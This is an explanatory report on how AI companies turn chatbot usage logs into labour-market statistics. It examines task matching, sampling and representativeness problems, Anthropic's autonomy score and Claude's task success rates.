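# Using chatbot usage logs to measure AI use: autonomy scores, task success and the representativeness problem

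## How conversation logs become economic statistics

A chatbot usage log is a stored record of conversations between people and an AI product. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google publish statistics computed from the logs of Claude, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini. These statistics measure what kinds of work people use chatbots for, how much of a task they hand over and how often the AI completes it. Since 2025, economists have used them as evidence of how AI is entering the labour market. Every figure comes from people who chose to use one company's product. The representativeness problem is that these people may differ from a country's workforce or its population as a whole.

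In this report, a platform is one company's AI product or group of products. A surface is one way of reaching a model within a platform, such as the chat window, a coding tool or the API, which software (mostly run by businesses) uses to send requests to the model. A classifier is a language model instructed to give each conversation a label or score. Classifiers read the conversations, and people do so only for small accuracy checks.

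### Surveys and exposure scores

Surveys can estimate how many people use AI at work. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a Gallup poll in which 40% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in 2025, 19% weekly and 8% daily. Polls have the advantage of counting people who do not use AI, but their accuracy depends on respondents' memory and candour. Someone who used a chatbot for eleven small tasks last week will probably not remember them all, and someone whose employer forbids chatbots may not admit to using one. Researchers also cannot ask each respondent about thousands of separate tasks.

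For task-level detail, economists turned to exposure scores, which rate how much of an occupation's work AI could do. *AI and jobs* (Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviews the methods. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne had experts label a selection of occupations as automatable or not, then trained a statistical model on those labels to classify the rest. Michael Webb extracted verb-noun pairs, such as "diagnose" and "disease", from AI patents and looked for the same pairs in job descriptions. The reviewers object that all these methods rate technical feasibility and ignore the costs, laws and social attitudes that decide whether anyone adopts the technology.

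Usage logs let researchers check forecasts against observed AI use. In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) compared Claude use with the older scores and found that the scores had a mixed record. Webb had put the highest exposure near the 90th percentile of wages, but Claude use peaked among mid-to-high earners such as programmers and fell at the top. Handa and colleagues also compared a forecast that 80% of US workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected with their own finding that 57% of occupations showed AI use in at least a tenth of their tasks. These two percentages are hard to compare because the first counts workers and the second counts occupations, giving a job with two million workers the same weight as one with two thousand.

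### From a broken printer to a percentage

Handa and colleagues at Anthropic ran the first large study of this kind, and later studies keep much of its design. They used Clio, an Anthropic tool that has Claude itself read conversations and reports only aggregate results.

The measurements are based on O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) explains that O*NET divides about 1,000 occupations into some 19,000 tasks, each worded for a particular job. It groups these tasks into about 2,000 detailed work activities, then 332 intermediate ones, then 41 general ones, all of which cut across jobs. Occupations also link to codes in the Standard Occupational Classification, the US government's official list, where codes beginning with 15 cover computer and mathematical jobs and those beginning with 43 cover office and administrative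 support.

In an invented example, a school secretary writes to Claude because the office printer has lost its network connection. The message contains an error code, a list of settings, and the secretary's name and the school's phone number. Claude suggests a fix, the secretary reports a new error, and the third attempt works.

The first step is to sample conversations. For its main analysis, Anthropic took one million conversations from Claude's free and individual paid plans between 16 and 23 December 2024, including the printer conversation. A single week can easily be unrepresentative, especially the week before Christmas. Anthropic replaced seven-day samples with continuous daily sampling in the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index. In the new data, personal use rises from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, and tax conversations were eight times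 as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May.

The next step is to remove personal details, so a conversation about a printer problem keeps the problem but loses the name and phone number. *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's version of this step, which runs before any other processing. Filters remove contact details, financial records, government identifiers and health information, and random identifiers replace the ones in the log so that nobody can link a conversation back to its wider record.

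A language model then writes a short summary of the conversation, such as "user wants to restore a printer's network connection". Google then discards the full text, groups similar summaries into clusters, and writes a summary for each cluster. Its pipeline labels these clusters, while Anthropic's main analysis labels each conversation individually.

Anthropic first screened for work-related use by having a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, answer yes or no to whether the conversation could "possibly involve an occupational task". The printer conversation passes easily, and so would one about a home printer. Other prompts add labels to the same conversation, including the pattern of interaction and, in later editions, scores for autonomy and success.

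Matching to a task is the hard part because nearly 20,000 task statements did not fit into a prompt, so Anthropic arranged them in a tree. Software sorted similar statements into groups of about 40, and Claude proposed a broader heading for each group. After merging and renaming, the tree had 12 top headings, 474 middle headings and the 19,530 original tasks. The classifier starts at the top and chooses the best option at each level. In the printer example, it might choose the branch on information technology systems, then one on troubleshooting, and finally the O*NET task "Diagnose, troubleshoot, and resolve hardware, software, or other network system problems".

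The pipeline then credits that task's conversations to the occupations that list it, splitting the count evenly if there are several. Suppose three computing occupations list this task and 6,000 conversations in the sample match it. Each occupation receives 2,000, including a third of a count from the secretary's conversation.

Before releasing results, the companies remove small groups. Anthropic removed any task with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five accounts. Google discards clusters with fewer than 10 users, and Microsoft, in the workplace study by Counts and colleagues, required at least five users from five customer organisations. The printer task meets all these thresholds. In the published totals, the conversation adds one full count to "Computer and Mathematical Occupations", the group that made up 37.2% of Claude use in the study, and nothing to office and administrative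 support, where the secretary works.

The pipeline records what kind of work a conversation resembles, but not the user's job. Handa and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that some nutrition questions come from dietitians and others from people planning their own meals. Even after the screen, 23% of the conversations in their data were not for work, and most of those still matched an occupational task.

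### How good the labels are

Anthropic's researchers checked 150 task assignments by hand and judged 95.3% acceptable at the top level of the tree, 91.3% in the middle and 86% at the level of single tasks. They drew this sample from conversations where users had left feedback, which may not be representative of other conversations.

In a second, more revealing check, they took a different sample of 2.8 million conversations, let Clio sort it into clusters and matched the clusters, rather than each conversation, to O*NET tasks. The correlation between the two methods' results was at least 0.95 for broad occupational groups, 0.70 for single occupations and 0.47 for single tasks. Many O*NET tasks are near-duplicates, so two sensible methods can assign the same conversation to different tasks. Statements about computing work as a whole are fairly reliable, and much more so than rankings of individual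 tasks.

Microsoft's researchers used the 332 intermediate work activities instead of the job-specific tasks. A model first describes what the user wants and, separately, what the AI does. It then selects the activities that match each description, and a conversation may match several. These activities can also be hard to tell apart. Tomlinson and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and found about 0.51 between two people and 0.40 between people and the pipeline.

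A task suppressed from the published data may still have users, but too few in that sample to meet the cut-off. A cut-off of fifteen conversations in a sample of one million is 0.0015%. If the sample grows to fifteen million and the cut-off stays at fifteen conversations, a task needs only 0.0001% of conversations to count as one where people use AI. Measures of how many tasks AI has reached can therefore grow with the sample even when behaviour stays the same. Tomlinson and colleagues avoid this problem by setting their threshold as a share of activity, 0.05%.

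OpenAI protects privacy in its regular data releases, called Signals, by adding random noise to the counts. The amount of noise depends on how much one message could change the published tables. A message falls into at most one cell of any table, can enter at most 21 tables, and has a weight of at most 1.5, so the largest combined shift is √(21 × 1.5²), or about 6.87. Scaling the noise to that figure leaves an outsider little chance of learning about any particular message from the tables. The noise also makes the counts less precise, especially for small groups such as single US states.

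### What the first study reported

In December 2024, software and writing tasks made up nearly half of Claude use. About 36% of occupations showed use in at least a quarter of their tasks, and only about 4% in three quarters or more. Handa and colleagues also sorted conversations into automation, where the user hands over a task, and augmentation, where the user works on it or learns together with the AI. They counted 43% as automation and 57% as augmentation, but warned that they could not see what people did with the answers afterwards.

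These figures are now historical, because the models behind them are long out of date and much of Claude's work has moved from the chat window to Claude Code, a coding tool, and Cowork, which carries out longer tasks. But the questions and most of the methods have stayed the same.

### The main datasets

OpenAI's first large study was *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). It excluded business and education accounts, people under 18 and anyone not logged in, according to the United Nations University's summary, *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) continues the series, most recently to September 2026. Anthropic's *Economic primitives* report (2026) on Claude use separates chat results from API results. Its sample included about a million records from each, according to Business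 Data Solutions' summary, *Anthropic Economic Index* (2026).

| Dataset | Sample | Dates | Surfaces | Left out | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, Handa and colleagues | 1 million | 16–23 Dec 2024 | Claude.ai, free and Pro | Business accounts, API | Conversation |
| Claude, Anthropic, January 2026 | About 1 million chats and 1 million API records | Nov 2025 | Claude.ai; API | API traffic routed through other companies | Conversation; request-response pair |
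| Claude, Anthropic, June 2026 | Continuous daily sample | Spring 2026 | Chat, Cowork, Claude Code, API | API traffic routed through other companies | Conversation or session; request-response pair |
| ChatGPT, Chatterji and colleagues | About 1.58 million | May 2024–July 2025 | Consumer ChatGPT | Business and education accounts, under-18s, logged-out users | Message |
| ChatGPT Signals, OpenAI | 100,000 a month (version 1.0) | July 2024–Sept 2026 | Free, Go, Plus, Pro | Enterprise accounts, the coding tool Codex, under-18s | Message |
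| Copilot, Tomlinson and colleagues | About 100,000, plus 100,000 with a thumbs rating | Jan–Sept 2024 | Free Bing Copilot | Users outside the US | Conversation |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, Counts and colleagues | 105,000 conversations; 175,274 prompts | 14–22 Feb 2026 | Workplace chat | Use inside documents, education, data under EU storage rules | Conversation; prompt |
| Gemini, Iscenko and colleagues | 14,653,926 | 6–19 April 2026 | Gemini app, AI Mode in Search, unpaid API | Paid API, Google Workspace | Interaction |

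The unit in the last column affects how much weight each task gets. If the secretary had needed thirty messages to fix the printer, a dataset of conversations would count the episode once, but in a dataset of messages it would be thirty times as likely to turn up as a single quick question. A program that sent the same thirty requests through the API would leave thirty request-response pairs. Message counts therefore give more weight to tasks that take a lot of back-and-forth, and API counts give more weight to tasks that businesses run in bulk.

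Even the companies do not clearly distinguish conversations from messages. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, which announced the study by Chatterji and colleagues, describes it as based on 1.5 million conversations, whereas *What ChatGPT Users Want*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports 1.58 million messages from just over 1.1 million conversations.

Counting accounts instead of conversations helps check whether heavy users skew the results. Handa and colleagues found almost the same distribution across occupational groups either way, which suggests that heavy users did not distort it much for Claude in late 2024. This may not hold for coding tools, where one person can start many long sessions in a day.

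### Four populations

The statistics in these datasets describe conversations, but readers usually want to know about people. They might have at least three groups in mind.

The population closest to the logged conversations is the platform's users. Estimates about users have to account for how often each person writes, since some write fifty times a week and others once a month. If 40% of a platform's conversations concern software, the share of its users who ever ask about software could be well below or well above 40%.

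A broader population is everyone who uses AI on any platform. Tomlinson and colleagues call their data one slice of the AI market, and note that people use ChatGPT more for writing and Claude more for coding and mathematics. Many people use more than one product, so some of the apparent difference between users may come from the same people choosing different tools for different tasks.

The widest group is everyone in a workforce or a country, including non-users. An adoption rate is the share of a defined population that uses AI, so its denominator must include the whole group, but a log has no record of people who never opened the product. Iscenko and colleagues note that Gemini logs do not represent people who have not adopted AI.

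Much of the confusion in public discussion comes from conflating these groups. For example, the finding that 36% of occupations use AI for at least a quarter of their tasks is based on at least 15 conversations, from at least five accounts, for each of those tasks. None of those accounts has to belong to someone who works in the occupation. Physical therapists reached the one-quarter mark through tasks in research and patient education, and a good part of those conversations could have come from patients asking about their own back pain.

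### Why a million conversations do not settle it

Large samples do solve one problem. For a share p in a random sample of n conversations, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). At a share of 50% and a million conversations, that comes to about 0.1 percentage point. With the 100,000 messages a month in OpenAI's Signals it is about 0.3, and with Google's 14.65 million interactions it is below 0.03. (Conversations by the same person tend to resemble each other, so the true margins are somewhat wider.)

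The formula measures how far the sample may differ from the log it came from. The log's difference from the workforce depends on selection, the process by which some people and tasks enter the data and others do not. Suppose 10% of workers use a platform, half of those users write code for a living, and 5% of all other workers do. Coders will make up 50% of the platform's records but only 9.5% of the workforce (0.10 × 50% + 0.90 × 5%). The error of 40.5 points equals the share of workers missing from the platform (0.90) times the gap between users and non-users (45 points). This error doesn't depend on sample size, so adding a billion conversations would not reduce it.

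Real gaps are about this large. When Anthropic surveyed Claude users in 2026 and linked about 9,700 of them to their usage, roughly 30% worked in computer and mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of US employment, and 12% were women. By the formula above, the sampling error on the 30% is less than one percentage point either way. Most of the occupational gap probably reflects who uses Claude, but some comes from comparing an international group with American jobs, and some from the survey itself, since people chose whether to answer and Anthropic dropped infrequent users.

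Estimates of how much chatbot use is for work also differ between platforms. Counts and colleagues estimate 82 to 89% for Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat and cite 27% for ChatGPT. Iscenko and colleagues report 14% for Google's conversational products. The classifiers use different definitions of work, which explains some of the spread. The rest is to be expected, since one company sells its assistant to employers and another puts it in a search engine.

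## Claude's autonomy score

Matching a conversation to a task doesn't show how much of the task the user handed over. Someone with a broken printer may want to learn how to fix it, get a second opinion or have the problem solved for them, and these requests have different implications for people who repair printers for a living. Anthropic measures delegation in two ways. Since its first study, it has labelled conversations as automation or augmentation. Since January 2026, it has also scored each one from 1 to 5 for how much decision-making the user left to Claude. The two measures can move in opposite directions, as they did in early 2026.

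### Five types of interaction

The older measure sorts conversations into five types. Anthropic groups two of them as automation and three as augmentation. In the table below, the examples of automation come from Anthropic's June 2026 edition and the others are invented.

| Type | Group | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | Gives Claude a task, with minimal back-and-forth | "Translate this document" |
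| Feedback loop | Automation | Hands over a task and gives feedback as needed | "Edit this email", then "make it more casual" |
| Task iteration | Augmentation | Works on a task together with Claude | Drafting a lesson plan section by section |
| Learning | Augmentation | Asks for information or an explanation | Asking why printers lose their connection |
| Validation | Augmentation | Asks for feedback on their own work | Having a finished budget checked for mistakes |

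The school secretary's printer conversation would probably count as a feedback loop, since the secretary tried each fix and reported the error. But feedback loops look very similar to task iteration, because both involve several rounds. Someone could reasonably say that the user who asks for a more casual email is working on it together with Claude. This ambiguity is a problem because feedback loops count as automation, while task iteration counts as augmentation.

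*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), which builds an exposure score from Claude data, interprets the groups in terms of control. Under augmentation the user controls how Claude performs the task, and under automation the user delegates that control largely or entirely. But the labels mostly reflect how the user and Claude interact, so a user who keeps tight control through a single, very precise instruction may still be counted under automation.

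### Directive use in 2025

In September 2025, Anthropic's *Economic Index* reported that directive conversations had risen from 27% to 39% of Claude.ai use, and concluded that users were trusting Claude with more autonomy. Within coding, the share of requests to create programs had risen by 4.5 percentage points and the share for debugging had fallen by 2.9, which suggested that people were getting more of what they wanted in one exchange. By November, the directive share had fallen to 32%.

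The table gives the full series for Claude.ai, with the March figures from Anthropic's own summary of its January 2026 report.

| Sample | Augmentation | Automation | Directive alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
| March 2025 | 55% | 42% | – |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |

The rows do not add up to 100% because some conversations fit none of the five types (3% in November).

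Subtracting the directive share from the automation share gives a feedback-loop share of about 14% in January, 10% in August and 13% in November. Because feedback loops rose between August and November, automation fell only four points while directive use fell seven. The directive and automation series are easy to confuse. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* puts automation at about 40% of chat queries in the August data, compared with 49% in Anthropic's own series. The lower figure is close to the directive share, so the two figures may measure different things.

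The January 2026 edition of *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the autonomy score, suggests that directive use fell because new product features encouraged people to stay and collaborate. Between August and November, Claude gained the ability to create files, a memory that persists between conversations, and Skills, which let users customise workflows. The explanation is plausible for files, since someone who receives a spreadsheet may well ask for another column. Memory could have the opposite effect, because a user who no longer has to explain the background can manage with one message.

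The school calendar is another possible explanation. Each sample covered a single week, and the August week fell during school holidays in many countries, while the November week fell in term time. Students returning to their coursework would change the mix of conversations even if nobody changed their habits. However, Appel and colleagues found that the shift towards augmentation occurred across a broad range of occupational groups, and that it came mainly from task iteration and much less from learning. This makes it less likely that homework alone explains the shift.

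Then there is the classifier. Anthropic labelled the August conversations with Claude Sonnet 4 and the November ones with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Appel and colleagues note that different models can produce different labels and describe the effects as modest, but the change they are trying to explain is only seven points. Suppose Sonnet 4.5 would have labelled 36% of the August conversations as directive, where Sonnet 4 labelled 39%. Then three of the seven points would come from the new classifier and only four from users. The way to find out is to run both models on the same sample, which separates the two effects exactly:

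change in published share = (new model on November − new model on August) + (new model on August − old model on August)

Appel and colleagues conclude that the underlying trend is still towards automation and that the August figure overstated its speed. The evidence for this is thin. Directive use rose five points between January and November, while the product, the users and the classifier all changed. In the next sample, from February 2026, Anthropic found that augmentation had risen slightly again on Claude.ai and automation had fallen sharply in the API.

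### What the score rates

Appel and colleagues define AI autonomy as how much decision-making users delegate to Claude, ranging from active collaboration to full delegation. The June edition labels the ends of this scale "none" and "extreme". The classifier writes out its reasoning before giving a number.

Their example of how autonomy differs from the older labels is the request "Translate this paragraph into French". It is highly automated, because the user hands over the whole job in one message, but it involves little autonomy, because the original text determines most of what the translation must contain. Similarly, in the June results by type of output, calculations, translations and short questions and answers score lowest. Apps, websites, games and presentations score highest, because there are many acceptable ways to make them and someone has to choose among them.

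The API shows the same split on a larger scale. In November 2025, 64% of API records were directive, compared with 32% of Claude.ai conversations, yet Claude.ai users gave Claude more autonomy on average. This makes sense given what businesses send through the API. One of the recurring requests was to sort emails into predefined labels, which needs no human in the exchange and leaves Claude almost nothing to decide. (API records are also single request-response pairs, so the classifier cannot see decisions that Claude made earlier in a longer job.)

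In the February 2026 sample, augmentation rose slightly on Claude.ai, which suggests less delegation, but the average autonomy score also rose, which suggests more. Anthropic lists the higher score, along with a lower reading level and shorter tasks, among several signs that the average request had become simpler. A higher autonomy score therefore does not mean harder work, since a newcomer who asks for party food ideas makes a simple request but leaves nearly every choice to Claude.

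This may also explain why Appel and colleagues, in the first edition to use the score, found the same average autonomy of 3.5 for two dissimilar groups of requests, one for developing and debugging software and the other for managing personal life. The average for all Claude.ai conversations was 3.4. The two groups differed much more on other measures. Claude estimated that the software requests would take a professional 3.3 hours without AI, compared with 1.8 hours for the personal ones. The software prompts required 13.8 years of education to understand, and the personal ones 9.1. About 64% of the software requests were for work, compared with 17% of the personal ones.

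Chance cannot explain the match. The smaller group had 26,460 conversations, and scores between 1 and 5 cannot have a standard deviation above 2, so the margin of error is at most about 0.02. The two groups may mix open and closed requests in similar proportions, or the score may combine two kinds of latitude. A developer may leave the design of a program to Claude after months of seeing it do good work. Someone who types "plan my week" may leave just as much open because they did not bother to give details. The difference between trust and vagueness would matter a great deal to an economist, but a classifier given only the conversation has little basis for telling them apart.

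### Chat and Claude Code

In the June 2026 edition, Claude Code sessions averaged 0.37 points higher on the autonomy score than conversations in chat and Cowork. Claude Code scored higher for 26 of the 31 types of output compared, and the difference for scripts and code snippets was 0.53 points.

This gap could arise because people use Claude Code to make different things, such as more apps and fewer explanations, or because they make the same things but leave more of the decisions to Claude. Anthropic attributes about a third of the gap (roughly 0.12 points) to the mix of outputs and about two thirds (roughly 0.25 points) to greater delegation on the same tasks.

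The difference between products is clearest for blog posts and articles. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced one took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that did so had a single human prompt. Anthropic says the requests were similar.

Each output type covers a wide range of tasks, though. A script might be ten lines that rename some files or a program that runs a company's nightly backups, and people probably use Claude Code more for the second kind. Some of the two thirds may therefore reflect bigger tasks within the same output type.

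Another possible explanation is that Claude Code runs on better models. Opus, the most capable class in the comparison, served 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. Among conversations served by Sonnet, a smaller model class, the gap narrows to 0.26 points. Anthropic infers that the product probably matters more than the model.

This inference doesn't account for differences between the two products' users, which remain even when the model is the same. People who install a coding tool are more likely than people who open a chat window to be programmers, to know what Claude does well and to have a way of testing the result. If they would delegate heavily in any product, then giving Claude Code to everyone else would not raise their scores by 0.26. The same selection problem makes Claude's users unrepresentative of the workforce. A fairer test would compare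 the same person's sessions in both products. Anthropic already samples individual users' sessions across Claude.ai, Cowork and Claude Code for its survey, so it may have the data to do this.

### The trouble with averages

All these results are averages of scores on an ordinal scale. Averaging treats every step on the scale as equal. A 4 means more autonomy than a 3, but nobody has shown that the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 1 to 2.

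The mean autonomy score hides how the scores are spread. The mean is 3 if every conversation scores 3, but also if half score 1 and half score 5. In the first case, users share the decisions with Claude in every conversation. In the second, they make all the decisions in half of the conversations and leave nearly all of them to Claude in the other half. A firm planning its staffing would want to know which case applied.

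The unequal steps can even change which group has the higher average, while the five levels stay in the same order. Suppose the top level, "extreme", is so far above the rest that it should count as 7 instead of 5. The split sample then averages 4, more than the uniform one. If instead the bottom level, "none", is far below the rest and should count as −1 instead of 1, the split sample averages 2, less than the uniform one.

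The gap of 0.37 for Claude Code is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean that 37% of sessions moved up one level, or that about 9% moved from 1 to 5. Claude Code scores higher than chat under any spacing of the levels only if, for every level, its share of sessions at or above that level is at least as large as chat's. That seems likely because many types of output show the gap, but the average alone cannot establish it.

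Researchers can check some of this in the January release. According to Anthropic's *Data Documentation* (2026), it treats autonomy as a continuous variable and includes the mean, median, standard deviation and a histogram. In the invented example, the standard deviation is 0 if all the scores are 3, but 2 if they are split evenly between 1 and 5. Anyone who cites an autonomy average would do well to include the histogram or report the share of conversations that score 4 or 5.

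### How Anthropic checked the score

Appel and colleagues drafted several versions of their new classifiers and compared the results with a human researcher's ratings on a small set of Claude.ai conversations. As in the earlier checks of task labels, they could read only conversations where users had sent feedback, for privacy reasons. For the API, they used a mix of internal and synthetic data. They acknowledge that neither source fully represents real traffic.

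They revised or discarded the versions that performed badly. They then tested whether it helped to have the model write out its reasoning before answering. This substantially improved the results for three measures (autonomy and two estimates of working time), so they kept it for those and dropped it for the rest. The report includes nine new classifiers.

Appel and colleagues held all nine measures to a standard of "directional accuracy" and describe them as meeting it, but warn that none is exact and that they may deviate somewhat from human ratings. If one group of conversations scores clearly higher than another on a measure, it probably does involve more of what is being measured. The autonomy score can therefore support the claim that building a website leaves more to Claude than translating a letter, but a score of 3.4 can't be read as "Claude makes most of the decisions", and a rise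 from 2 to 4 doesn't show that autonomy has doubled.

Even comparing two groups requires assuming that the classifier makes similar mistakes in both. If it added 0.3 points whenever Claude produced a lot of text or code, comparisons between chats of similar length would be fine, but most of the gap between Claude Code and chat would be an artefact. Across types of output in chat and Cowork, average autonomy rises with the median amount of text processed, with a correlation of 0.68. This may be because large projects involve more choices, but a classifier biased towards long outputs would produce the same correlation. Human ratings of matched Claude Code and chat sessions would help to show whether the classifier has this bias. The January checks used chats and API data, and came five months before the Claude Code comparison.

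Outside data support some of the other new measures. Claude's estimates of working time correlate with the time software tasks actually took, and its estimates of the education behind a prompt correlate with the schooling of workers in the matching occupations. Appel and colleagues offer no comparable benchmark for autonomy.

A scale with observable criteria would be easier to check. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), a study of how much autonomy software developers are willing to give AI, also uses five levels, but ties them to specific features of the developers' written answers, such as whether the AI only makes suggestions, and whether a person must approve its work before it takes effect, can override it afterwards, or only watches. Raters who disagree can point to the words that justify their ratings. But such criteria require people to say how they supervise the AI, and chat users rarely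 do.

### Working time, approvals and interruptions

Many researchers use "autonomy" to mean something other than freedom to make decisions. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and benchmarks, defines an agent's autonomy as the degree to which it acts without user involvement, and separates this from capability, or how well it performs on tests. Under this definition, the natural measures of autonomy are how long the AI works alone and how often a person steps in.

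Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed each turn in Claude Code, from when Claude starts working to when it stops because it has finished, has a question or has been interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

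Working time also has flaws as a measure of delegation. A faster model finishes the same job sooner, so it appears less autonomous even though the user has delegated just as much. But researchers can measure working time without a classifier, and in the same unit for every session.

The study also looked at how people supervise Claude Code, which by default asks for permission before each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. It also notes that experienced users may take on harder projects that need more correction.

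The 1-to-5 score could miss this shift completely. If a developer asks for a game, leaves the whole design to Claude and approves every file by hand, the session would score high on latitude, although Claude never acts without permission. Another developer might give exact instructions for renaming 4,000 variables and turn on automatic approval. Claude would then work unattended for a long stretch with almost nothing to decide.

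Differences between experienced and newer users are another reason to keep the measures separate. In Claude Code, experienced users give Claude more freedom to act without approval. On Claude.ai, people who had signed up at least six months earlier were less likely than newer users to use it directively and more likely to iterate. This contradicted Anthropic's earlier guess that sophisticated users would typically automate. Both findings can be true because they concern different products and different behaviour, but it would be wrong to generalise from Claude Code that experienced users "give AI more autonomy".

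The agent study has its own autonomy score, which rates single tool calls in the API from 1 to 10. (A tool call is one action by the model, such as running code or sending a message.) A low score means that the agent seems to be following explicit human instructions, and a high score means that it seems to be operating independently. Automatic meeting reminders averaged 7.6 and routine checks on the health of a computer system averaged 8.0. These tasks involve few real choices and would probably score low on a scale of decision-making, but they score high here because no person appears to be directing them at the time. The researchers gave Claude no rigid criteria for each level so that it could consider factors they had not anticipated, and they advise using the scores only for comparison.

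None of the logs reliably shows whether anyone checked the work. In the agent study, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way. When the researchers checked by hand, they found that Claude had sometimes marked human involvement where there was none, so the true share within the visible records is probably lower. But a company's staff may also review the output later, in systems that Anthropic cannot see. Chat logs show even less about checking, because a user who copies out an answer may spend an hour verifying it or not verify it at all.

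Reading all of an AI's output can be impractical anyway. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at the company worked six times as many hours as employees did. Even for non-technical staff, reading all of their agents' output would take half the working week. Employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents. Anthropic is an extreme case, but it shows that people can delegate far more work than they are able to check.

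A ratio of six to one does not mean that agents did the work of six people for every employee, because an agent and a person produce different amounts in an hour and some of the work would never have been done otherwise. The same caution applies to every measure of delegation. Whether Claude replaced labour in the printer conversation depends on whether the secretary would otherwise have called a technician, spent the afternoon on the problem, or used the printer down the hall. The closest measure in the January data is Claude's estimate that users could have completed the task themselves in 88% of conversations, but this does not show how many would have done so. A conversation about building a website could get a high autonomy score whether the user would otherwise have hired a designer or was just building the site for fun.

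## Claude's task success rate

A user can leave every decision to Claude and still get a useless result, so the autonomy score doesn't measure success. Anthropic published its first task success rates in January 2026, in the edition of the Economic Index that introduced the autonomy score. Claude reads each transcript and judges whether Claude completed the task, and the success rate is the share of transcripts judged successful. In November 2025 it was 67% on Claude.ai and 49% in the API. Anthropic then used these judgements to lower its estimate of how much AI could raise US productivity.

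### How Claude marks its own work

In the documentation for its released data, Anthropic defines the variable as "Whether the task was successfully completed". The full prompt is in an online appendix. Anthropic's analyses treat the result as yes or no, so a conversation that produced three good sections of a report and one bad one has to count as either a success or a failure.

Appel and colleagues compared versions of the classifier with a human researcher's ratings and found that a simple version matched them more closely than a nuanced, complex one. A long list of criteria may lead a model to fail more answers that a person would accept as good enough. The main report gives no error rates, so readers can't tell how often the simple version was wrong.

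The human researcher also had only the transcript to go on. In the printer example, the judgement is easy because the school secretary reports that the third fix worked. If the secretary had stopped writing after the second suggestion, the transcript would not show whether the printer was working or the secretary had given up. Factual mistakes are even harder to judge, because Claude is marking its own work. If a gap in its training leads Claude to give a wrong answer about tax law, the same gap can lead it to mark the answer as correct.

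Programming gives better evidence of success, since code can pass or fail a test. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, uses two measures. Judged success comes from a classifier that reads the whole session and labels it as success, partial success, failure or no clear goal. Verified success also requires at least one concrete sign that the work succeeded, such as passing tests, code saved to the project's history, or explicit confirmation from the user.

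Claude's success rate depends heavily on the measure used. When Claude rated the user as a novice at the task, 77% of sessions reached at least partial success but only 15% reached verified success. For users rated intermediate or higher, the figures were 91–92% and 28–33%. Counting partial success includes work that may have been of little use, while requiring verification misses work that succeeded without leaving proof. The verified rate also depends on how much users say. Managers had the highest verified success rate in sessions that produced code, slightly above software professionals, and Anthropic suggests that managers may be more likely to confirm that they got what they asked for.

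In the June 2026 edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) reported that 93% of chat and Cowork conversations produced an identifiable output, such as an explanation, a document or a piece of code. This is a much lower bar than task success, because an explanation that is entirely wrong still counts as an output. Free Press Journal's *AI Adoption Soars as Anthropic Report Highlights Productivity Gains* (2026) nonetheless described the result as 93% of conversations "producing useful outcomes".

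### The November 2025 results

| Group | Records | Judged successful | Estimated time without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Claude.ai conversations | 999,875 | 67% | 3.1 hours |
| Software development requests | 147,984 | 61% | 3.3 hours |
| Personal life management requests | 26,460 | 78% | 1.8 hours |
| All API records | About 1 million | 49% | 1.7 hours |

Most of these conversations used Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the rates are a poor guide to what newer models can do. Appel and colleagues attribute the gap in success rates between software and personal requests to the greater difficulty of software requests, which need more specialised knowledge and which users are less likely to be able to complete alone.

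That is probably right, but the two kinds of request also have different standards of success. A program either runs or produces an error message, which the user will often paste into the conversation. Someone who asks for a weekly meal plan gets a plausible one almost every time, and the transcript ends before they try it. The classifier may therefore catch more of the failures in software, which would explain part of the 17-point gap.

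The API result is more puzzling because the success rate is 18 points lower than on Claude.ai, even though API tasks are shorter on average and ought to be easier. The mix of work explains little of this gap. Computing tasks make up 52% of API use and 36% of Claude.ai use. If all computing conversations on Claude.ai had the 61% success rate of the software requests, the other conversations would have to average about 70% to produce the overall 67%. Raising the computing share from 36% to 52% would then lower the overall rate by only about 1.5 points.

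### Single exchanges and whole conversations

Most of the gap may come from what Anthropic counts as a record. On Claude.ai, a record is a whole conversation, while in the API it is a single request and response, even when that exchange comes from the middle of a longer job.

The printer conversation counts as one success out of one, or 100%, but if its three exchanges were logged as separate API records, they would probably count as two failures and one success, or 33%. The secretary would have a working printer at the end in both cases.

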